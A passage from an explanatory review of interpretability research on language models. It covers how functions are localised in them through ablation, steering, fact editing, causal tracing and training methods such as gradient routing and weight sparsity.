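Copying in values from an unrelated question also lowered the margin, typically by 85 to 92 per cent of the amount needed to reverse it. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer, which requires no information about Simba. But unlike the constant neurons in the first study, these groups responded to the content of the question. When Yavuz used a group chosen for one question on another, with values from that question's own first step, it had little effect.

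### Controls for a group lesion

Removing a random group of the same size is a weak control, because it can only show that the chosen units matter more than average, which is also true of outliers and units with a large constant output. A better control uses random units from the same layers with similar typical activity. Resample ablation, which replaces the chosen units' values with their values on other inputs of the same kind, is better still. If the damage then disappears, as it did for Yavuz's capitals, the units carried nothing specific to the question.

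One random group is also too few. If the chosen group were no different from a random one, removing it would still do more damage than removing any one of 19 random groups one time in 20. An experimenter therefore needs at least 19 random groups, all less harmful to remove, to reach the usual 5 per cent standard for a single model and task. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used four, and Yavuz used one per question. Averaging over many tasks or questions makes up for this in their overall results, but not in the result for a single task or question.

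Testing for specificity takes a second function with its own group. Let L_A(S_B) be the loss on task A after removing the group chosen for task B. A double dissociation requires both

L_A(S_A) > L_A(S_B) and L_B(S_B) > L_B(S_A).

In Jamaa and colleagues' experiment, the theory-of-mind half of this condition was not met on any of the three tests. Xu and colleagues showed that removing value neurons harms mathematics more than recall, but they did not remove a group chosen for recall, so recall may just be harder to disrupt. The two tasks should also need answers of similar length. Even then, a double dissociation does not prove that the parts are specialised. The transistors whose removal stopped only one game were not specialised for that game.

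The contrast between removing chosen units and removing random ones can vanish when the lesion is large, so experimenters should try several sizes and report the damage at each. They should choose the units on one set of examples, measure the damage on another, and repeat the selection on fresh data to see whether they get the same units. They can then remove subsets of the group to see how much of it the effect requires.

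If the function survives, the experimenter should run the localiser again on the damaged model, because a test on the intact model can miss backup units like those in GPT-2. If the second run finds new units, removing both groups together will show whether the function had a backup.

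## Stimulating and editing networks

Stimulation can find redundant parts that ablation misses, but it can also implicate a part that plays no role. Suppose that in the OR system, where either A or B alone produces the output, nothing ever activates B. Switching B on would still produce the output every time, which could wrongly suggest that the system uses B. Ablation gives the right result here, because removing B has no effect.

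This mistake is easy to make in a transformer, because later layers read only the running total in the residual stream. If one attention head normally adds a vector u, and an experimenter makes another head in the same layer add u instead, later layers receive the same input. The experiment shows that later layers respond to u, but not which component normally adds it.

### How steering works

Researchers build a steering direction from examples. They run the model on texts that involve a concept, such as sentences about Paris, and record the residual stream h at one layer. They then subtract the average for a set of baseline texts:

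d = (mean of h with the concept) − (mean of h on the baseline).

The subtraction removes what the two sets share, such as features of ordinary prose. When the model processes a new prompt, the experimenter adds a multiple of d to the stream at that layer.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, averaged the stream from the fiftieth token of each story onwards, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. Some of the directions also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers removed the patterns that accounted for half of the variation in a set of neutral texts.

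A steering direction can raise some neurons and lower others, wherever they are, so steering doesn't need similar neurons to lie together as they do in area MT. The current from an electrode can't do this. Suppose a concept corresponds to a pattern in which 50 neurons rise by 1 and 50 others fall by 1. A current that raises all 100 by 1 has an overlap of 50 − 50 = 0 with that pattern. If the concept raised all 100 instead, the overlap would be complete.

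Experimenters usually check that a random direction of the same length does not work as well. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), directions built from images made vision-language models more likely to predict the intended emotion and, on average, less likely to predict the others. Random directions changed the log-probabilities by at most 0.31 on average and did not favour one emotion in this way.

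### Strength, layer and the inverted U

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested steering in 17 open models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They first added a fixed multiple of d and measured the probability of the first token of the target word. By this measure, steering became steadily more effective as the Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

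The strengths were not comparable, however. The length of d varied between 0.12 and 0.27 of the length of the stream, with no clear relation to the size of the model, so the same multiplier could push one model more than twice as hard as another. Wu and colleagues therefore used

h′ = h + c‖h‖ d/‖d‖,

where c = 0.5 always adds a vector half as long as the stream. They acknowledge that equal values of c may still not have equal effects, since later layers in different models can respond differently to the same push.

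They also changed the measure of success to log p(T) − log p(C), where T stands for words linked to the target concept, such as "Paris" and "Eiffel", and C for words linked to a similar concept, such as Tokyo. As the strength c increased, the effect rose to a peak at a low to intermediate value, then fell. By contrast, some of Olds's rats kept pressing the pedal at the same rate as the current rose to fifteen times the threshold.

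Rescaling accounts for part of the decline. If d is at right angles to the stream, the next rescaling reduces the original content to 1/√(1 + c²) of its strength. This is 97 per cent at c = 0.25, 71 per cent at c = 1 and 24 per cent at c = 4. At c = 4, later layers can make little use of the prompt.

Generated text breaks down much sooner. When Wu and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B for a short everyday story and added the Paris direction at c = 0.2, the main character looked out at a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower, and the story stayed fluent. At c = 0.35, the model only repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France". Rescaling is not the reason, because the original content would still have had about 94 per cent of its strength. More likely, each "Parisian" increases the chance of another because the model's earlier output is part of its input.

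The effect depends on both layer and strength, so Wu and colleagues chose these two settings using some concepts and tested them on others. They used 24 concepts in matched pairs. A concept passed if its own direction favoured its words over its partner's, its partner's direction did the reverse, and random directions favoured neither set of words.

| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, fixed layer and strength | Pass rate, settings chosen on other concepts |
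|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The fixed setting used a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, with c = 1. The search always selected a layer about 80 per cent of the way through. The two columns are only roughly comparable because they come from different selection procedures and the second uses a longer list of concepts.

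At the chosen settings, the effect grew by an estimated 0.31 with each doubling of model size (95 per cent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). Even at the top of that interval, the effect would grow by only about 3.3 from the smallest of these models to the largest, whereas it fell by 10.3 between the 1.7B and 4B models. Steering also worked in the five models with 24 billion parameters or more, although the researchers tried fewer settings on them.

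Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting any one of three things (the units, the measure of success or the fixed setting) removes the apparent growth with size. Their breakdown supports this only for the measure of success, because all four versions they compare already use the corrected measure. None of the four shows a significant trend, but one confidence interval runs from −2.87 to 4.05, which doesn't rule out a large trend.

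A high pass rate also doesn't mean the model writes sensibly about the concept. The weakest push in this test was c = 0.25, not far below the strength at which Llama's story collapsed, so the setting that most raises the probability of "Paris" may also ruin the text. Many of the sentences used to build the Paris direction also contain the word "Paris", so a direction that only promotes that word could pass. Wu and colleagues suggest repeating the test with directions built without the names.

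### One neuron or a direction

In the same study, the researchers held the single MLP neuron most selective for a concept at a fixed value. This degraded the output without bringing out the concept, while a direction across many neurons did steer the model. They give no figures for the comparison, so it is hard to know how general the result is.

The neurons were also less selective than they first appeared. In one representative model, a neuron's average activity with and without the concept differed by about six standard deviations on the examples used to choose it. On new examples the difference was about two, and for several concepts it was smaller than for made-up concepts. A neuron that ranks first among many thousands probably does so partly by chance.

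Stimulating a single neuron can also be a poor way to control a concept, because the neuron's output vector may align only weakly with the concept's direction. Suppose the cosine between the two is 0.1. To move the residual stream one unit along the concept's direction, the neuron has to add a vector of length 10. The part at right angles to that direction has length √(10² − 1²) ≈ 9.95, so nearly all of the change is in other directions. Single neurons may still be effective for some functions, since Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons with a large influence on whether a model judges a statement true.

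### Language lesions in the same models

Wu and colleagues also looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in all 17 models. They ranked neurons by the size of a·∂L/∂a, where a is the neuron's activity and L is the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token). This estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron were silenced. They then set the top neurons for each language to zero and measured the rise in loss on sentences not used for the ranking.

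Let L_zh(S_en) be the rise in loss on Chinese after removing the English neurons, and so on. The selectivity of each lesion is

s_zh = L_zh(S_zh) − L_en(S_zh) and s_en = L_en(S_en) − L_zh(S_en).

The Chinese lesion was significantly selective in all 17 models, but the English lesion was in only five. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the Chinese neurons raised the average surprisal per token of one Chinese sentence by 10.7 nats, which is equivalent to dividing a token's probability by about 44,000. The average for the matching English sentence rose by 0.5 nats.

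The sum s_zh + s_en was significantly positive in every model. Chinese may be more easily disrupted than English, but that would not change the sum. If every targeted lesion does an extra amount of harm f to Chinese, s_zh rises by f and s_en falls by f. In Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, s_zh is 8.8 and s_en is −4.2, so even the English lesion did more harm to Chinese. s_zh is also lower in all seven Qwen models (1.0 to 3.3) than in any of the others (4.6 to 9.8), as expected if Qwen's developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, used more Chinese text in training.

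The asymmetry depends on how the researchers rank the neurons. When they ranked neurons by how much more strongly each fired for one language than the other, the Chinese and English lesions were each selective in seven of nine models. By these counts the asymmetry disappears, though Wu and colleagues describe the result as a reversal. A neuron can fire strongly for a language without being necessary for processing that language. The test used only 12 sentences per language. It also used zero ablation, so some of the damage may come from removing a constant output.

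The choice of ranking also affected which number neurons the researchers found. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with a number's size, they found only neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily as the number increases. When they used a ranking that allowed for nonlinear relationships, they found neurons in every model that respond most to a number in the middle of the range.

### Knowledge neurons and weight editing

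Work on facts has relied on interventions of this kind from the start. In 2022, Dai and co-authors identified "knowledge neurons" for individual facts. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), Dai's team checked these neurons by suppressing and amplifying their activity and seeing whether the model expressed the fact less or more. If a neuron adds z to the margin of the right answer, setting its activity to zero removes z, and doubling it adds another z. Both tests can succeed even when many other neurons contribute to the same fact, so they show that a neuron contributes to the fact, not that the fact is stored only there.

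Meng and co-authors developed causal tracing in the same year. The researcher first runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. In a third run, the researcher keeps the noise but restores one part of the network to its value from the first run, and calculates

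fraction restored = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised).

Restoring a single layer's contribution usually has little effect, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers together. On average, restoring MLP contributions in the early and middle layers has a large effect at the last token of the subject, which here is the end of "Needle".

Meng and co-authors then edited facts at such a site with a method called ROME. It treats the last table of weights in an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key k into a value v = Wk. The key k* is the MLP's internal activity at the last token of the subject. An optimisation procedure finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, and the edit changes the weights to

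W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*),

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For another key k, the output changes by v* − Wk* times the ratio (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*, which should be small if the subjects have little in common. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can edit many facts at once.

The edit can also badly damage the model. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) made GPT2-XL place China in Antarctica, using a prompt that began with the single token "China". The denominator in the formula was about a thousand times smaller in magnitude than usual, so the change to the weights was correspondingly large. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold.

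The optimisation looks for any v* that makes the later layers produce the new answer, whether or not the old fact was stored at that site.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing shows where to edit. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Although ROME and MEMIT normally edit somewhere in layers 4 to 9, tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers edited each fact at nine different layers and scored the result by

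rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new answer.

At layer 6, the default for ROME, the score correlated at −0.13 with the tracing effect, so edits worked very slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

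These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. That largest gain came when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt, which is the task most like tracing.

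They suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. The edit can come before or after the point where the fact normally enters, as long as later layers can still turn the change into the new answer.

In an example from Benz and colleagues, an edited fact became the top prediction at an earlier layer than the original. They edited layer 17 of GPT2-XL so that it would say Elon Musk was born in Germany, then projected the residual stream at each layer onto the vocabulary to find the top-ranked word. "Germany" ranked first from layer 24. Before the edit, "South", from "South Africa", ranked first only at layer 42. They also found that tracing can depend on wording, since three sentences about the Eiffel Tower being in Paris gave layers 12, 16 and 20. These are single examples chosen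 to demonstrate a tool, so they don't show how often either effect occurs.

The mismatch was only partial in a different kind of language model. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) examined models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing again pointed to early and middle MLPs at the last token of the subject. Editing worked best at that token and much less well after the subject, so tracing indicated the right position in the text. Edits succeeded over a broad range of layers, but the best range only partly overlapped with the traced one, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying them.

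They also found that an edit can depend on the exact state they optimised it for. The masked models learned one-token answers well but did much worse on longer ones, such as "Inter Miami" as Lionel Messi's new team. The researchers had optimised the edits on prompts with the whole answer masked, but as the models fill in a longer answer, they pass through states in which only part of it is visible. Including those states in the optimisation largely restored the edits.

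Developers of editing methods still use tracing. *Moir* (2026) uses it to choose a run of neighbouring layers for each model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) chose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B in a similar way, but also compared eight ranges directly on 1,000 facts. This practice is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result, because tracing averaged over many facts may indicate a workable range even if it gives little information about where to edit a particular fact.

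### Random attention heads that work as well

The mismatch also appears outside fact editing. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, revisited an earlier study in which researchers made the model Alpaca-7B more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Those researchers had chosen the heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones.

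Wang and Veitch first confirmed that steering the chosen heads worked much better than steering random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. This meets the usual standard for good evidence that the chosen heads are special, but Wang and Veitch had built the steering directions from the same activity they used to choose the heads. A head whose activity carries little information about truth gives a noisy direction, and steering it may fail only for that reason.

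To compare sets of heads fairly, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit to each set. They trained a small change to the heads' output that made truthful answers more likely than false ones. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way worked about as well as training the attention outputs of all the layers. So did editing many sets of 16 random heads, including sets where ordinary steering had had no effect.

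They then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five were each enough. None of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. If the sample is representative, around 200 of the model's heads would work, but the real number could be far from that because only 24 were tested.

One objection is that training can build a new mechanism into almost any head, so this test doesn't show which heads the model normally uses. Wang and Veitch would largely agree, since they argue that a successful edit is weak evidence of location. They tested one behaviour in one model, and editing the chosen heads still worked slightly better on multiple-choice questions. An experimenter who wants to use editing as evidence should at least edit the comparison sites equally well.

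### Emotion directions and preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues' experiment resembles the search for reward sites more closely than most work on language models does. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, such as putting data into tables, and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. They then split the activities into two groups and added an emotion direction, at half the average length of the stream, while the model read the descriptions in one group.

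Steering with the "blissful" direction raised activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would then win about 77 per cent of them with "blissful" steering and 15 per cent with "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well each emotion's natural activation had predicted the model's preferences before steering.

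As with the value neurons, this does not show that the "blissful" direction is a reward centre. The researchers steered the model while it read the description of an activity, so steering may only have made the activity seem more pleasant, as adding a pleasant adjective would. Hong (2026), in *Emotion Vectors*, repeated much of the study on Llama 3.1 8B and reports that nine of 11 checks passed but that steering behaved notably differently.

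### A subspace in place of an area

In July 2026, Anthropic published a more demanding test of localisation, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory in which many specialised brain processes share information through a common workspace. The researchers looked for a set of directions that played this role in Claude models.

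For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated how a small change in the stream at one layer affects the model's tendency to produce that word, either at that point or later in the text. Averaging this over a thousand prompts gives one direction per word. Usually only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the stream.

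To swap two concepts, the researchers measured how strongly each one's direction was present and exchanged the two amounts, leaving the rest of the stream unchanged. This removed the old signal as well as adding the new one. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", its top answer became 6, although the prompt names neither animal. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

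The direction for "spider" might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8". The researchers therefore compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers directly. The animal swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number.

The researchers also tested whether swapping activity in the rest of the stream had the same effect. For 90 questions, they built a direction for the middle step by averaging activity over other prompts, much as in ordinary steering, and split it into the part inside the workspace and the remainder. The workspace part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 per cent of the questions, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they held the workspace part at its original value, swapping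 the remainder changed the answer only 6 per cent of the time, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the workspace.

The researchers also removed the workspace by deleting the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on the questions with a middle step fell to near zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and find answers in a passage about as well as before.

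Yet even here, a concept is not in one place. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and replaced the model's internal direction for the language's name with the direction for another, such as French. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" direction was active in all of these tasks, but replacing it changed the answer only in some, so the model must have some other representation of the language that guides its writing.

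The researchers defined the directions by their effect on the model's words, so the method favours finding that the directions control what the model reports. Questions with a middle step give stronger evidence, because the word swapped in is not the answer. The workspace is much less compact than an area of cortex. It extends from about a third of the way through the network to just before the end, and its directions run across the whole stream.

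### What successful control proves

Setting a site's value can show that the site can be used to control the output or that the function normally sits there, depending on which values the experimenter may use. Let y(x, s) be the output on input x when the site has the value s, and let s(x) be its normal value on x. The site can be used for control if some value of s produces the desired output. To show that the site normally carries the information, the experimenter has to restrict s to values such as s(x′), from another natural input x′, and show that the output changes as expected if the site carried the information in x′.

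ROME and the trained edits to attention heads pass the first test by searching for whatever value works. Causal tracing uses a value from a natural input, which helps explain why it can disagree with editing. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. The spider experiment is closer to the second test, and is stronger evidence because the researchers also blocked and deleted the signal.

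Redundancy complicates the second test, as it does ablation. If another site still carries the original information, the output may not change until the experimenter changes both sites at once.

Someone who wants to correct a fact or change the subject of a story only needs to find a place where an edit works, provided that the side effects are small. Monitoring requires more than that. Wang and Veitch point out that if changes in unrelated places can alter a behaviour, watching the place where an edit worked won't reliably show when the model is about to behave that way.

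## Training networks to keep functions in one place

Ordinary training doesn't control where in a network a function ends up, which is one reason tracing and editing can identify different locations. Pope expected engineers to do better by aiming for interpretable designs, and researchers have since tried to control a function's location during training. A demanding test of their methods is to delete the chosen part and retrain the network briefly on the missing material. If the network has a usable copy elsewhere, the function persists after the deletion or returns quickly during retraining.

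### Dropout and the number of copies

Dropout, the random silencing of neurons during training, should work against localisation. Pope's figure of three neurons per concept is one case of a general rule. If dropout silences each neuron with probability p, all m copies of a concept disappear together with probability p^m. Keeping that probability down to ε takes

m = ln ε / ln p

copies, rounded up. For ε = 0.001, the network needs three copies at a drop rate of 10 per cent, five at 20 per cent and ten at 50 per cent.

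Dropout is turned off after training, so all the copies of a function remain available. If each copy can perform the function alone, lesioning one should usually leave the function intact, while stimulating one should activate it.

But a network can also protect a concept by spreading it thinly, so that each of n neurons carries 1/n of the signal. Dropout normally scales up the surviving neurons to make up for the silenced ones, and the total then varies by a standard deviation of

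√(p / ((1 − p)n))

times the signal. At a drop rate of 10 per cent, that is 19 per cent of the signal for three neurons and 3 per cent for a hundred. In a network that uses a hundred, deleting one neuron removes 1 per cent of the signal and doubling its output adds 1 per cent, so stimulation works no better than a lesion. Pope's calculation assumes complete copies, which dropout does not guarantee.

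*On the importance of single directions for generalization* trained small networks to read handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The networks tolerated losing about the same fraction of their neurons as dropout had silenced in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels deteriorated quickly, as one would expect if they had made just enough redundant copies to survive training. Networks trained on correct labels held up about equally well at all three rates, so most of their robustness must have come from something other than dropout. Chinchilla developed self-repair without dropout, which also suggests that dropout is only one cause of redundancy.

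These results come from lesions, so they don't test the prediction about stimulation. To test it, an experimenter could train otherwise identical networks at several drop rates and count how many neurons must be stimulated to bring out a concept in each.

### Gradient routing

During training, each example produces a gradient, which gives the change to every weight that would reduce the network's error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to restrict which parts of the network learn from which examples. If a is a layer's output, they replace it with

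μ·a + (1 − μ)·stop(a),

where the mask μ is 1 for neurons that may learn from the example and 0 for the others. The function "stop" keeps the value of a but blocks the gradient. The network therefore computes exactly what it would have computed anyway, and only the learning changes.

In a small network that compresses images of digits into 32 numbers, the researchers routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A new decoder trained on the second half alone reconstructed 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is stronger evidence than a deletion would be that the second half held little information about 0 to 4, because a new decoder would have learned to use information that the original network stored there but did not use.

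The researchers also chose in advance a site where they could stimulate a network, much like an electrode site in a brain. While training a language model with 303 million parameters, they routed what it learned from predicting the token "California" to a single number in the residual stream. Adding to this number in the finished model steered its text towards California. The number had also become associated with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed those tokens. They call this absorption. Once part of a network has become useful for a subject, the network also uses it for related examples, which reduces the pressure to learn the same thing elsewhere.

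Absorption matters for deletion because nobody can label every example of a subject. Cloud and colleagues added extra neurons to a model with 28 million parameters, routed stories about forests and trees to them during training, and then deleted them. When the labels missed some of these stories, this method removed more of the subject than leaving the labelled stories out of training did, even after the models were retrained on 64 stories about the subject. With complete labels, leaving the stories out was the most resistant to retraining, and gradient routing did only about as well as RMU once the researchers allowed for general damage to the model. RMU makes a trained model forget a subject by corrupting its representations of that subject.

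Their largest model had 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers and deleted those neurons. They then trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary web text to repair general damage, and for 20 steps on two texts about hazardous biology.

| Loss per token | Before deletion | After deletion | After both kinds of retraining |
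|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

The deletion initially harmed ordinary text slightly more than biology. Biology fared worse only after retraining, when the model gave biology tokens about 17 per cent less probability than at the start, and ordinary tokens about 3 per cent less. The difference remained when the researchers excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than those words. Cloud and colleagues call the results striking, but most of the damage to biology had disappeared after retraining. Without a comparison model that had never learned virology, it is hard to say how complete the removal was.

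Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made that comparison with an improved version of the method. It blocks updates to the weights themselves, closing one route through which the chosen examples could still train the rest of the network. It also switches off the designated part while the model trains on some of the other examples, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to confine knowledge of biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer.

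After deleting this part, they retrained the whole model on a mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did.

| How the researchers removed biology | Retraining steps needed | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
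| Training biology into a designated part and deleting it | 350 | 92 million |

The training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the model needed about two-thirds of that amount again to recover. It relearned about as slowly as models that had never seen the articles, which is good evidence that no usable copy of the biology knowledge survived. The model was also slightly worse at general text, which alone could slow relearning. When Shilov and colleagues allowed for this, its later progress matched that of the model trained without biology articles. The method therefore has at best a small advantage over ordinary filtering, though its advantage over RMU is large.

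They measured leakage in smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 per cent as many. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The trend is encouraging, but frontier models are thousands of times larger.

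The improved method needs only slightly more computing to reach the same performance on general text. Shilov and colleagues give the increase as 5 per cent in one part of their paper and 6 per cent in another. They used prediction error to measure the models' knowledge, because the models were too small for useful tests of dangerous abilities. They also expect that someone could restore some of the missing knowledge by putting it in the prompt.

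Moving a function that a network has already learned is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries this with biology knowledge in a pretrained mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. The method adds new experts to hold that knowledge. With gradient masking alone, the score for target knowledge left in the original parameters was 68.4 per cent. Masking keeps new examples from updating the original experts but does not erase what is already stored in them. Adding measures that make the original experts forget biology and route it to the new ones lowered the score only to 64.3 per cent, before a separate clean-up step.

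### Sparse weights

Pope also expected sparse connections to make networks easier to interpret. A neuron that takes input from thousands of others can easily reassemble a concept spread over many of them, but if it takes input from only a few, the network works better when the concept is kept in one neuron.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The models learned to write Python code, and the researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

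The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same general performance. In one model, the circuit for closing strings had nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another distinguished single from double marks, and an attention head copied the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues found that the model could still do the task when they held every component outside the circuit at its average value, and that ablating only the circuit severely harmed performance. The second result is evidence against a backup ready to take over, but ablation can't show how fast the ability would return with retraining.

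Some redundancy remained even in these models. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, attention layers 2 and 3 write closely matching signals to the same number in the residual stream. Replacing layer 3's signal with a scaled copy of layer 2's raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 nats per token, while setting layer 3's signal to zero raised it by 0.004. The copies still count as clustered because removing that one number from the stream removes both.

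The bracket circuit also let the researchers predict a mistake. The circuit finds the depth of nesting by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the average and make the model fail to close the outer bracket. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits clear, and they doubt that such models will ever reach the frontier. Adding sparsity after training may take less computing. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that models with up to seven billion parameters kept their original loss with only about 0.4 per cent of their attention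 connections. Their method limits which positions in the text exchange information, but it leaves the weights dense, so a function could still be spread over many neurons.

A sparse model can have small circuits for chosen tasks, yet most of its weights may still lack a simple explanation. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single MLP weights and had a language model write a short rule for when each one matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least three-quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most a quarter. On fresh text, 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models reliably passed, far more than the 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models.

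### Self-ablation

A network can learn to use few components without permanently losing its connections. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) added small gates that score the neurons and attention units on each input. During training, the network ran once normally and once with only the k highest-scoring units in each group, and it learned from the errors of both runs. The researchers discarded the gates after training.

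Unlike dropout, which silences neurons at random and so penalises a network for relying on any one of them, self-ablation penalises it for relying on more than k. If ten neurons share a signal equally and only two may stay active, the restricted run loses 80 per cent of that signal.

Ferrao and colleagues trained models with about three million parameters on children's stories and searched for the circuit that completes a sentence with the right name. The circuit had 79 connections in the ordinary model and between 30 and 70 in the self-ablating models. Perplexity was 5.73 for the ordinary model, 6.58 for one of the two self-ablating models with 30 connections, and 6.97 for the worst self-ablating model, 22 per cent higher than the ordinary model. Keeping fewer units did not reliably give a smaller circuit. Among models whose gates used only local information, the one that kept four units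 had a circuit with 30 connections, while the one that kept two had 54.

A smaller circuit is weak evidence that the function sits in one place, since the search can miss a copy elsewhere in the network, as in an OR system. The normal run also puts no pressure on the network to remove such a copy. Ferrao and colleagues suggest tests of deliberate forgetting as future work. Deleting the circuit and briefly retraining the model would be a good start.

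### Giving units a position

Neurons in an ordinary transformer layer have no meaningful neighbours, but a designer can assign them positions. In *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024), the units of a language model lie on a two-dimensional sheet, and training rewards neighbouring units for responding alike as well as rewarding accurate prediction. One way to write such a loss is

L = L_prediction + α(1 − corr(r, c)),

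where r lists how similarly each pair of units responds, c lists how close together the units are, and α sets the strength of the spatial term.

Rathi and colleagues found clusters of units that respond to recognisable kinds of text, in an arrangement that resembles the human language system. Clustering was expected, because the training loss directly rewards it. The clusters also correspond to categories of grammar and meaning, which is more interesting because the loss does not include those categories.

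*Topoformer* (2025) restricts connections to nearby units instead of simply rewarding similar responses, which brings it closer to the wiring explanation for clusters in the cortex. It reports that every layer of a large BERT-type model, which learns by filling in missing words, developed an orderly layout without a significant loss of performance. This supports the idea that short connections can produce clusters, although an artificial network can't show that they did so in brains.

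Keeping a function in one place would shorten the search for it. Suppose 50 units in a sheet of 32 by 32 carry a function. If they form one compact cluster, ablating 50 neighbouring positions can remove nearly all of them, and an experimenter can find the cluster by centring the ablation on each of the 1,024 positions in turn. If they are scattered, the same ablation removes only two or three of them wherever it is centred. Similarly, stimulating a patch would have a specific effect only if the units are clustered.

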